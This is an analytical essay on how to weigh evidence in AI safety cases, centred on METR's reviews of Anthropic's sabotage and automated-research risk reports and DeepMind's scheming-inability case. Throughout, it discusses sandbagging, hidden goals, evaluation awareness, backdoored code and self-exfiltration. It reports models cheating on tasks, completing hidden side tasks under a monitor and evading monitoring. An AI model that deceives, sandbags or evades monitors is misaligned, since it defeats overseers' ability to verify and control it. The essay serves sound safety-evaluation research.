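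The reviewers gave no numerical estimates in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The third and most persuasive reason is that the main disagreements were about whether the tests represented the abilities and carried over to real use, not about how to add up the results. In the example of the hiding task, an assessor who trusts the test might put the second probability at 0.3, while one who doubts it might put it at 0.7. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure would then be 0.5 for the first assessor and 0.125 for the second, so a single published figure would only reflect which assessor's view of the test was used.

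Yet a verbal rating can hide the same disagreement. If both assessors settle on "weak to moderate", a reader can't tell that they agreed about the first probability and disagreed about the second. The assessors could preserve that information without claiming much precision by giving a range for each probability and saying what would narrow it.

The three questions are the most reusable part of the method, because another team could ask them of any test. That team might not reach the same ratings, though, because nothing fixes the boundary between "weak" and "moderate". The review itself is inconsistent about the tasks on influencing decisions and exploiting oversight. Its appendix on weighing evidence calls them weak evidence of Gemini's lack of stealth, but a later appendix calls them "weak evidence against" DeepMind's claim. On the Kemeny-Oppenheim scale, the first description would be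 a number just above zero and the second a number just below it. The verbal scale made this slip easier because it has three grades of confirmation but only one of disconfirmation, which leaves no grade for weak counterevidence.

The two team members who weighed the evidence said that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if time permits. This is a little too modest, because the review's summary includes the weak confirmation of DeepMind's claims among its main findings. But the reasons behind the ratings are more useful than the ratings. An engineer at DeepMind could build a control task after reading that a failure might reflect bad planning, but would not know what to do next after reading only that the stealth evidence was weak.

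### Rating procedures and records

Confirmation measures work best when there is a test that could have come out either way. But many assumptions in a safety case are about what people in the company do, such as who checks the model's code and how quickly they could shut the model down. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had hardly any evidence to weigh for its assumption about oversight, so they assessed it in prose instead of giving it one of their five ratings.

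Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, have a method better suited to assumptions of this kind. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) score every claim in a safety case in two ways. Procedural support is how far the company has formally specified a process for making the claim true. Implementation support is how far it can demonstrate that it has applied that process. They also rate the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claims it supports, and provide separate scoring tables for claims and evidence.

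A safety case for a driverless car might include the claim that remote staff will respond in time when the car requests help. A company with a detailed written procedure but no records of anyone following it has good procedural support for this claim and poor implementation support. If another company's staff respond quickly out of habit but nobody has written the procedure down, its implementation support is good and its procedural support is poor. With a single grade for the claim, the two companies might score the same, although the first needs to collect records and the second needs to write a procedure that will still work when its staff change.

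DeepMind's assumption about oversight would do badly on both scores. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind did not define who would review the model's work, who could approve it, how soon anyone could intervene, or how the model would be shut down. The assumption therefore lacks procedural support, and without a procedure there can be no record of people applying it. This diagnosis is more useful than a likelihood ratio would be, because DeepMind can see from it what to write down first.

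Waymo's two scores for a claim, which cover procedure and implementation, do not measure how strongly the evidence supports it. DeepMind specified its awareness tests, ran them as specified and released them for others to use, so a claim based on them might score well on both. The tests would still be only weak evidence that Gemini lacks awareness in real use. A company can follow a good procedure faithfully and collect evidence that would look the same whether its claim was true or false. For a claim about a model's abilities, evaluators therefore also need a likelihood ratio, or at least need to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

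Other people can repeat much of Waymo's method, which is its advantage. Two auditors with access to the same files should be able to agree on whether a procedure exists and whether the records show anyone using it, even if they disagree about how to imagine a stealthy model. In November 2025, Waymo announced that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry standards. A TÜV SÜD director said the work was about "demonstrating procedural rigor and implementation evidence", which is close to the distinction that Schnelle and colleagues draw. However, Waymo presents the audit as a check on its methods and processes, which is different from scoring every claim again. The announcement is also Waymo's own account of the audit.

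Schnelle and colleagues intend the scores mainly to help a company decide internally what to improve. They describe the scores as a starting point for a broader assessment of whether a case is credible, and do not regard them as conclusive. The scores were not designed for developers to publish as proof of safety.

### Gaps in knowledge and links to fact

Some methods record what is missing from the evidence instead of measuring what is there. Safety engineers at the University of York use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. A deficit is similar to a defeater but not the same. For example, the deficit "nobody has tested the model with its tools" leads to the undercutting defeater "the model may be stealthier with its tools, so the test results don't apply."

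For each deficit, the engineers can ask what would close it and what difference that would make. The table applies these questions to the claim that Gemini is not as stealthy as the most capable humans. The deficits come from the external review, and the last column relates them to the likelihood ratio.

| Gap in knowledge | What would help to close it | Effect on the weight of a failed test |
|---|---|---|
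| DeepMind tested mainly the bare model | Testing the system that employees use | A capable system has fewer excuses for failing |
| The tasks differ greatly from sabotaging code or research | New tasks in those settings, or an argument that the old ones generalize | A failure bears more directly on the claim |
| Few people attempted the tasks, with noisy results | More participants with known skills | A better estimate of how often a capable agent fails |
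| Nobody has ruled out sandbagging | A reliable method of detecting it | Failure no longer fits a model that hides its ability |

Closing a gap may also reveal evidence against the claim. DeepMind would close the first gap by testing Gemini with all its tools, but if the model then passed the stealth tasks, the company's claim would probably be false. A developer that wants only to improve its score therefore has a reason to leave such a gap open and describe it as minor.

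Listing deficits doesn't require inventing probabilities, and an outsider can check the list by drawing up another and comparing the two. The external reviewers' list of defeaters, for example, included many that DeepMind had missed. But neither list shows which deficits matter most or includes those nobody has thought of. To decide which deficits are tolerable, engineers still have to judge how far each one weakens the evidence.

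In their August 2026 work on whether decision-makers understand the systems they approve, Barrett and colleagues start with a more elementary requirement, that an argument be connected to evidence and fact. They call this connection "tethering". The idea comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that understanding a subject partly means having a connected body of information that is "grounded in fact". An argument can be fully coherent without being grounded in fact, and Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-generated safety documents will often have this fault.

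To check the tethering, a reviewer follows a claim down through the argument to see what it ultimately rests on. The authors rely on the techniques for weighing evidence to judge whether that link is sufficient, so tethering supplements confirmation measures. It is particularly useful for claims that nobody can test yet. The links may be direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but when it is very high, a case may have to rest on theoretical and structural arguments, and the reviewer has to ask what facts those arguments depend on. As an extreme example, the authors applied their method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. No experiment could settle the book's conclusion, but a reader can still ask which of its premises rest on observations of present systems.

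Any careful reader with access to the safety case could trace the links between a claim and its evidence, but two readers could easily disagree about whether a link is good enough, especially when it is an analogy. For example, DeepMind's comparison of its models with supervised employees has some basis in fact, so a reviewer who required only that much would have to accept it, whatever its other weaknesses.

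Barrett and colleagues add that a claim may be false and still be good enough for the decision. Engineers routinely simplify, and the paper follows Elgin in calling a useful simplification a "felicitous falsehood". Confirmation measures don't account for this, because they compare the claim being true with it being false. "Employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm" is false as worded, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A company that gave a model access to a few harmless files might still find it true enough, but one that let the model change the software on millions of computers would not. The assessor would first have to state how wrong the claim could be without changing the decision, then judge how strongly the evidence supports that more modest claim.

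## Rating an argument separately from its conclusion

A reviewer can believe a developer's claim and still think the developer argued for it badly. Suppose a company claims that its model can't write working malware, and its only evidence is that three employees spent an afternoon trying to get the model to do it and failed. Outside researchers have spent months trying and have also failed. A reviewer who knows about their work has good reason to believe the claim, but the company's argument is still poor.

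The claim is true if the model can't write malware, whatever anyone knows about it. It is supported if the available evidence makes it likely. Even when there is plenty of evidence for a claim, the document meant to establish it may present very little of that evidence.

METR rates the argument separately from the conclusion in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In all three reviews, published between October 2025 and May 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. In 2025 it also thought Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support that conclusion, but by May 2026 it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate.

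### METR's three ratings

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, the reviewers rate each major claim in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic judged the strength of its own evidence correctly.
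- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, either from Anthropic's report or from other sources.

The words "or from other sources" distinguish agreement from rigour. METR can use anything it knows, including its own tests of a model, to decide whether it agrees, but it rates the rigour of the case that Anthropic made.

METR also grades each issue it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about all or part of a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to change the key conclusion. The worst issue under a claim sets that claim's rating for information or rigour, so a claim with only minor issues is rated "sufficient" and a claim with one significant issue is rated "significant issue(s)". METR has no such rule for agreement, which it rates as "agree",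 "mostly agree" or "uncertain" without defining the boundaries between them.

Ratings for adequacy of information measure how clearly a company presents its evidence, not how well the evidence supports the conclusion. A company could get the best rating by clearly describing a tiny experiment. In May 2026 METR rated the information behind Anthropic's conclusion "sufficient" and, in the same document, called the evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who saw only the table of ratings would probably misunderstand the rating.

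### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company argues that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considers eight pathways to such a catastrophe, including code with hidden backdoors and a model that copies itself out of the company's control. It also makes four general claims:

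- **Claim 1:** models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently from one situation to the next.
- **Claim 2:** Anthropic's alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- **Claim 3:** Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
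- **Claim 4:** Opus 4.6 is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm without great difficulty while Anthropic's security and monitoring are in place.

METR reviewed the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revised version of 3 March. It rated the information sufficient throughout, so the table omits that rating.

| Claim | Rigour, February | Agreement, February | Change in March |
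|---|---|---|---|
| The risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree | None |
| The risk is also low for similar models within the report's scope | Significant issues | Mostly agree | None |
| Low risk on all eight pathways means low sabotage risk overall | Sufficient | Agree | None |
| Pathways 1, 4 and 8 add little risk | Significant issues | Mostly agree | None |
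| Pathways 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 add little risk | Sufficient | Agree | None |
| Claim 1: training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| Claim 2: the assessment found no evidence of them | Sufficient | Agree | None |
| Claim 3: the model could not have hidden them | Significant issues | Uncertain | None |
| Claim 4: the model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree | None |

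On Claim 1, METR objected that Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning as a source of bad goals, although such goals could also arise earlier, when the model learns from large amounts of text or from examples of good answers. Anthropic had also relied on the model's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had shown no warning signs despite wide use by customers. METR thought the two models differed too much for this to be very reassuring.

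METR readily agreed with Claim 2, because the claim only reports the outcome of a search. How strong that outcome is as evidence depends on Claim 3. Suppose that a model without dangerous goals would always pass the assessment, and that a model with them would have a 5% chance of passing undetected. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 20. If that chance were 80% instead, the ratio would be only 1.25, and a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals. Claim 3 is, in effect, that this chance is very small, and it is the only claim in the report about which METR was "uncertain".

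Anthropic had offered several kinds of evidence for it. Opus 4.6 still made careless mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, and Anthropic doubted that such an error-prone model could keep a secret across so many tests. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic had also tried its methods on models with planted faults. Its automated auditor identified 7 of the 10 faults, and one of the three it missed was quiet underperformance on research.

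None of this is strong, and Anthropic acknowledged this about SHADE-Arena. An 18% success rate is reassuring if a saboteur would need to complete many hidden actions undetected. If the attempts were independent, the chance of three successes in a row would be about 0.6%. But a model that needed only one success would have an 18% chance on a single attempt. The model that the auditor missed is also a worry for Pathway 1, in which a model deliberately does poor work across many safety research projects.

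METR was uncertain for two main reasons. First, it expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated deeply how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it used different detection procedures for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is very different from having a dangerous hidden goal, but an assessment that missed one kind of misbehaviour could have missed others.

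The three weak pathways are diffuse underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions within major governments. METR raised the same significant issue for all three, that Anthropic's argument relied on an alignment assessment that was not sensitive enough. Anthropic could therefore improve all three poor ratings by fixing this one problem.

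In the table, METR marked Claim 4 "agree" even though it found two significant issues. There was no testable statement of which abilities sabotage would require, and there were no direct measurements of the model's secret reasoning. METR also mentioned preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 sometimes evaded monitoring competently with its visible reasoning turned off, and it expected Opus 4.6 to do the same. It explained these objections at length but gave no separate grounds for agreeing, so a reader can't check whether the agreement is justified.

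METR doubted Claim 3 but still agreed with the main conclusion. That is reasonable up to a point, because the conclusion does not strictly depend on that claim. Anthropic said that none of its first three claims was sufficient alone, and even a model that had deceived the assessment would still have to get past monitoring and security. But METR's agreement was based partly on evidence that was not in Anthropic's argument. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if customers had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

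### The March revision and the 2025 pilot

Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of the February review. The updated edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists 6 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 8 and 15, but only Claim 1 changed in the table of ratings.

The other significant issue METR removed was its request for testable statements under Claim 4. Claim 4 kept its poor rating because measurements of secret reasoning were still missing, so the table doesn't show this improvement. METR kept a complaint in its overview about the lack of falsifiable predictions, even though it had dropped the more detailed version. METR advised readers to use the February review, which describes the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

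METR's rating of its agreement with Claim 1 rose from "mostly agree" in February to "agree" in March, although the model had not changed. If METR had learned something new about how Anthropic trained the model, the change would make sense. If Anthropic had just explained its reasoning better, only the rating for rigour should have risen. METR did not say which happened, so it is unclear what the agreement rating measures.

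METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, used the same three ratings but called the middle level "non-critical" instead of "significant issue(s)". METR agreed that the risk was very low and rated the reasoning sufficient for all nine pathways. Two pathways had an information problem, because Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a saboteur would need to take.

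In 2025, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that recognising a test or keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could learn to do either by instinct, without writing the thought down. The same worry later made METR uncertain about Claim 3, but in 2025 METR could set it aside more easily, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

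An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. The published version is the fair one to compare with the March 2026 review, since both describe a report that Anthropic had already revised. Both list 9 minor issues, but the number of significant issues doubled from 3 to 6. These counts are a rough guide at best, because METR could have divided the same criticisms into more or fewer issues. METR's wording is clearer evidence of the change. In 2025 it said that the evidence for the load-bearing parts of the report was rigorous enough, taken together, to support the key conclusion, but it made no such statement in 2026.

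### The review of the claim about automated research

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) on AI systems that automate research and development. If an AI could do most of the work of scientists in a field such as weapons development, or in AI itself, progress might accelerate enough to upset the balance of power between countries or leave people unable to control the results. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low because the model was not close to automating this work.

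Anthropic's tests alone could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have ruled this out if the model had scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. On another set, it reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

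METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains ratings for the premise, the step from the premise to the conclusion, and the conclusion:

| Part of the argument | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
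| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted both the premise and the conclusion but, for two reasons, was not sure that one followed from the other. An AI might speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate AI research before it could automate dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had not argued for it.

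In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence, it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of customer use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had substantially automated any relevant science. Anthropic had also privately shared details of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found these helpful but still thought it needed the outside evidence.

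A reader can have good reason to accept a premise even when the argument offered for it is too weak on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out 50% confident in the premise and needs to be 95% confident to accept it. The reader gives Anthropic's survey a likelihood ratio of 2 and the outside evidence a ratio of 30. The survey alone would raise the reader's confidence to 67%, which is far too low. Together, if they are independent, the two would raise it to 98%. But the outside evidence alone would raise it to 97%, so the reader would have accepted the premise without reading Anthropic's report.

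METR's outside evidence supports the premise well, since a model that could automate a whole science would probably have done so somewhere by now and somebody would have noticed. It is less useful for the step that METR doubted, because if a developer used Opus 4.6 to speed up its own AI research, the public might not hear about it for a long time. METR did see some of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which partly fills that gap, but Anthropic described that work as early-stage and had low confidence in its results. METR's agreement with the conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is incomplete by METR's own standards.

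### What a binary verdict would have recorded

A yes-or-no verdict could be about the conclusion or about the argument. The table shows how METR's findings would translate into each.

| Review | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Accept | Accept |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, both versions | Accept | Depends on the threshold |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Accept | Reject |

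If METR had published only a verdict on the conclusion, it would have written "accept" every time. Nobody outside the two organisations could have learned that Anthropic's evidence no longer supported its claim about automated research. Anthropic would also have had less reason to collect better evidence before its next report.

Readers often mistake the rejection of an argument for a rejection of its conclusion. If METR had given a verdict only on the argument in May, many readers would have concluded that it considered Opus 4.6 dangerous, although it believed, for other reasons, that the model was safe in this respect.

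Two binary verdicts, one on the conclusion and one on the argument, would have conveyed the main finding of the May review, so separating the two questions mattered more there than having several levels of rating. The grades were more useful for the sabotage report, where METR had no simple verdict to give on the argument. If a reviewer had to mark Claim 3 as either established or not, "not established" would be more accurate, and the whole case would then have failed the strict test in Assurance 2.0. METR's table instead shows that the doubt affects three pathways much more than the other five.

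### Problems with the scheme

METR chose which claims to rate in the May review. It described them as major pillars of the argument and said that Anthropic had not singled them out. The choice affects how the results look. The last of the five rows in METR's full table is Anthropic's statement that its reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident about the limits of Opus 4.6. METR rated this "sufficient" and "agree", as almost anyone would. METR put the assumption that AI research is an early warning for other fields in the same row as the statement about what Opus 4.6 can do, so neither has a separate rating.

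In its reviews of the sabotage reports, METR mostly followed the claims and pathways that Anthropic had set out. This leaves the reviewer less room to shape the result, but any assumption the developer omits gets no rating. METR noticed that the February 2026 report's list of load-bearing claims omitted a condition Anthropic had stated in 2025. Anthropic had said then that its conclusions relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR recorded the omission as a significant issue but still rated the pathway about sabotage at other developers "sufficient" and "agree". A reviewer could avoid both problems by first listing the assumptions the argument needs, whether or not the developer states them, and then rating each one.

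The severity grades are a bigger problem, because they depend on whether METR agrees with the final conclusion. If a reviewer has strong outside reasons to think that a model is safe, no flaw in the developer's argument can be graded critical. METR confirmed this in May 2026 when it wrote that, without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and classified some issues as "critical" if the answers had not reassured it. As a result, METR gave an argument that failed to support its conclusion in May 2026 a label equivalent to the one it gave an argument that succeeded in October 2025.

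Grading issues this way makes sense because an executive with limited time needs to know which flaws could change the decision. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters partly by their effect on the top-level claim for the same reason. But this grade should not double as a rating of the argument. METR could add another rating to its table, showing whether it would accept each claim on the developer's evidence alone. It already answered that question for the main conclusion in May, but only in prose.

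METR also tends to agree more with claims when it rates their reasoning higher. Its pilot review, its February 2026 review and the updated version of its May review contain 36 rated claims. METR rated the reasoning sufficient for 22 and agreed with all 22. Of the 14 claims with worse ratings for rigour, it agreed with 5, mostly agreed with 7 and was uncertain about 2. Some connection is natural, because a developer's report is often the best source of evidence about its model. But METR never recorded doubts about a well-argued claim for reasons outside the developer's report, which would be the opposite of its finding in May. Three reviews of one company are too few to show whether the rating scheme makes such a result unlikely or the situation just never arose.

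### Evidence from after the release

Customers were already using Opus 4.6 when METR began its work. Anthropic had planned to publish its sabotage report "shortly after the launch", so the company's public argument also came after the release. METR could legitimately count the uneventful weeks and months after the release as evidence about the model. But that evidence could not justify Anthropic's decision to release it, because nobody had it when the company decided.

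The quiet period is also much better evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a scientific field, many customers would have had reason to try it and announce their success, so the lack of credible reports is strong evidence that it can't. A model with hidden goals, however, might behave well for months because it was waiting to act on them. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could be misaligned in a way that made it avoid any action people might notice, although it thought this very unlikely for current models. Such a model would be almost as likely as a harmless one to produce a quiet record, so the record does little to settle METR's uncertainty about Claim 3.

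Evidence from deployment helps decide whether to keep a model available, but a new model has none. METR said that its May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from Anthropic. A developer can cite the previous model's good behaviour, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, but only to the extent that the two models are alike. Weaknesses in the argument carry over to the next report unless someone fixes them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings at "low", up from "very low" in February. METR agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, which does not show whether the new estimate is right. Its doubts about the alignment assessment are still a good place for a reviewer of the August report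 to start.

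## When several pieces of evidence share one weakness

Developers usually support an important claim with several pieces of evidence, because any one test may be wrong. A second test helps only to the extent that it could be right when the first is wrong. If the same fault would make both wrong, the second result repeats the first, and a reader who counts the tests will think the claim is better supported than it is.

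### Conditional independence

Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results behind them are conditionally independent. As Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, explain it, two things are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third exactly, learning one says nothing more about the other. For two results e₁ and e₂ and a claim c, this has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false:

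- P(e₁ and e₂ | c) = P(e₁ | c) × P(e₂ | c)
- P(e₁ and e₂ | not c) = P(e₁ | not c) × P(e₂ | not c)

Tests that are independent in this sense will still tend to agree, because they respond to the same ability. Suppose evaluators add a second test to the earlier hiding task, with the same chances of failure, 90% for a model that can't hide things and 30% for one that can. Evaluators who start out undecided should expect 45% of models to fail both, although only 36% would if the results were unrelated. This agreement doesn't weaken the evidence, because among models of either kind, failing one test makes failing the other no more likely. Two failures therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, two failures would have a ratio of 3, the same as one.

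The second condition is harder to meet, because "not c" often covers several situations. Littlewood and Wright stress that the third thing must be known exactly. In their model of a safety system, two kinds of evidence can be independent if we know that the system fails exactly once in a thousand demands, but not if we know only that it fails more often than that. Sandbagging causes the same problem. Among capable models that try, failures on two tests could be unrelated. Across all capable models, the failures could still be closely linked, because a model that sandbags would fail both tests.

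### DeepMind's eleven awareness tasks

DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's situational awareness with eleven tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that nine of them follow one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish its work without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests.

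Suppose that failing any one task has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all eleven failures were independent, their combined ratio would be 2¹¹, or 2,048, and an undecided reader would become 99.95% confident that Gemini lacks awareness. If the nine similar tasks always gave the same result, there would be only three independent failures, with a combined ratio of 8, and the reader would reach 89% confidence, leaving over 200 times as much doubt.

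The nine tasks would be only partly dependent, since a model might misread one and understand the next, but partial dependence weakens the evidence nearly as much as full dependence. Suppose a model without awareness always fails, and an aware model fails each task half the time, which gives the ratio of 2. Suppose also that 40% of aware models cannot handle configuration files and fail all nine tasks, while the others fail each one independently. The nine failures then have a combined ratio of only 2.5, which brings the total for all eleven tasks to 10.

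Even three may be too many, because the same weakness could affect all three groups. The tasks mainly have the model work as an agent on a Linux computer, and the reviewers note that a model could fail them because it gives up too easily or uses tools badly, regardless of how well it understands its situation.

### The limit set by a common cause

Some causes of error would affect every test an evaluator could run. One is sandbagging. Another is poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluators' prompts and software fail to draw out an ability the model has. Let s be the probability that a model with the ability would fail every test for a reason of this kind. The combined likelihood ratio then has a ceiling:

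- If the model lacks the ability, the probability that it fails every test is at most 1.
- If the model has the ability, the probability that it fails every test is at least s.
- The combined ratio is therefore at most 1/s, however many tests there are.

The table shows how quickly the ratio approaches the ceiling if a model without the ability always fails and if a capable model unaffected by the common cause has an independent 50% chance of failing each test.

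| s | 1 test | 3 tests | 11 tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2,048 | None |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5 |

If s is 0.05, tests of this kind can never raise an undecided reader's confidence above about 95%, and eleven tests already bring it within a fraction of a point of that limit. A single test's ratio is close to 2 in every row but the last, so the problem hardly shows until someone multiplies the ratios of several tests.

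*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a similar limit in safety engineering. Its example is a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands, assuming that the test demands are representative of real ones and independent of one another. If the engineers are only 99% sure that both assumptions hold, and cautiously treat the claim as false if they don't, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More testing can reduce the doubt that comes from the limited number of demands, but not the doubt about the assumptions.

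For AI models, the ceiling may also fall over time. DeepMind's reviewers warn that tests of stealth will be useful only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will by definition defeat them. The value of s may therefore be higher for more capable models, and the same tests that once gave a ratio near 20 may later give 5.

### Evaluation awareness and the size of s

The rate at which a model recognises that it is being tested can be a poor estimate of s, for several reasons.

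An average recognition rate doesn't show how often a model recognises every test in a set. If a model recognised each of eleven tests 60% of the time, independently, it would recognise all eleven only about 0.4% of the time. If the tests were so alike that it recognised either all of them or none, it would recognise all eleven 60% of the time. Tests built on one pattern add little evidence and may also be easy to recognise together.

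Recognising a test also matters only if the model then behaves differently. A model could note that a scenario looks artificial and still do its best. An estimate of s therefore needs to include both how often the model recognises tests and how this changes its behaviour. METR thought Anthropic had not investigated either deeply for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor elicitation adds to s even if the model never suspects it is being tested.

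The third difficulty is that s describes models that have the ability being tested. When that ability is situational awareness, these are the models best able to sandbag. DeepMind's reviewers object that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests designed to detect that awareness, so trusting the results assumes much of what they are supposed to show. The fact that an unaware model rarely recognizes tests is only weak evidence of what an aware one would do.

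Evaluators could try to measure s directly by giving the tests to models known to have the ability, including some that researchers had trained to hide it, and counting how many failed every test. But to show with 95% confidence that s is below 0.05, they would need 59 such models, none of which failed every test, and the models would have to resemble the one that the safety case is about. Nobody is likely to have 59 suitable models. It is more realistic to ask the developer to state how its conclusion would change under different values of s. The reviewers complained that DeepMind had provided neither a sensitivity analysis of this kind for sandbagging nor an argument for ruling sandbagging out.

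### DeepMind's either-or argument

DeepMind argues that Gemini has neither the stealth nor the awareness it would need to cause severe harm. Lacking either one would prevent such harm, so the conclusion still holds if one set of tests is misleading. This protection is much weaker if the same cause could make both sets misleading.

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that Gemini lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness. In the last column of the table, half of the reader's doubt about each claim comes from a 5% chance that Gemini has both abilities and sandbagged on all the tests.

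| Claim | Confidence if the doubts are unrelated | Confidence with a shared 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities | 99.0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini lacks both | 81.0% | 85.3% |

The shared cause makes the doubt about DeepMind's actual claim five times larger. But it reduces the doubt about the stricter claim that Gemini lacks both abilities, because the two ways of being wrong are now more likely to occur together.

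The external reviewers recommended the stricter claim, but for other reasons. The guidance they followed discourages either-or arguments because a case often needs both halves to justify enough confidence. They also thought that either ability could be dangerous alone. An aware model without stealth, for example, might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the approval of the people around it. The reviewers listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness as doubts about each branch but did not use them to object to the "or", though together they make a good objection. Switching to "and" would force DeepMind to claim less confidence, but the 5% chance of sandbagging would remain until other evidence reduced it.

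The two branches are not equally exposed, however. To sandbag deliberately, a model has to recognise the test, which takes some situational awareness. If DeepMind could show, without relying on Gemini's cooperation, that Gemini lacked this awareness, it would also remove much of the worry about the stealth tests. Showing that Gemini lacked stealth would do less to remove the worry about the awareness tests, since deliberately failing a task may require very little stealth. Better evidence about awareness would therefore help both branches, and the reviewers mention two sources that DeepMind didn't use: methods for examining a model's internal states, and elicitation techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities.

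*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) addresses a more general version of the dispute about "or". Bloomfield and Rushby require both of two diverse sub-arguments to be sound, and reject some authors' view that they are alternatives, so that a reader who dislikes one can use the other. They measure confidence by how much of the doubt the sub-arguments remove together. If two sub-arguments each give 49% confidence, the total is 74% if they are independent, but it could be as low as 49% if they remove the same doubts or as high as 98% if they remove entirely different ones. When assessors don't know how much the sub-arguments overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different amounts of overlap to see whether it matters.

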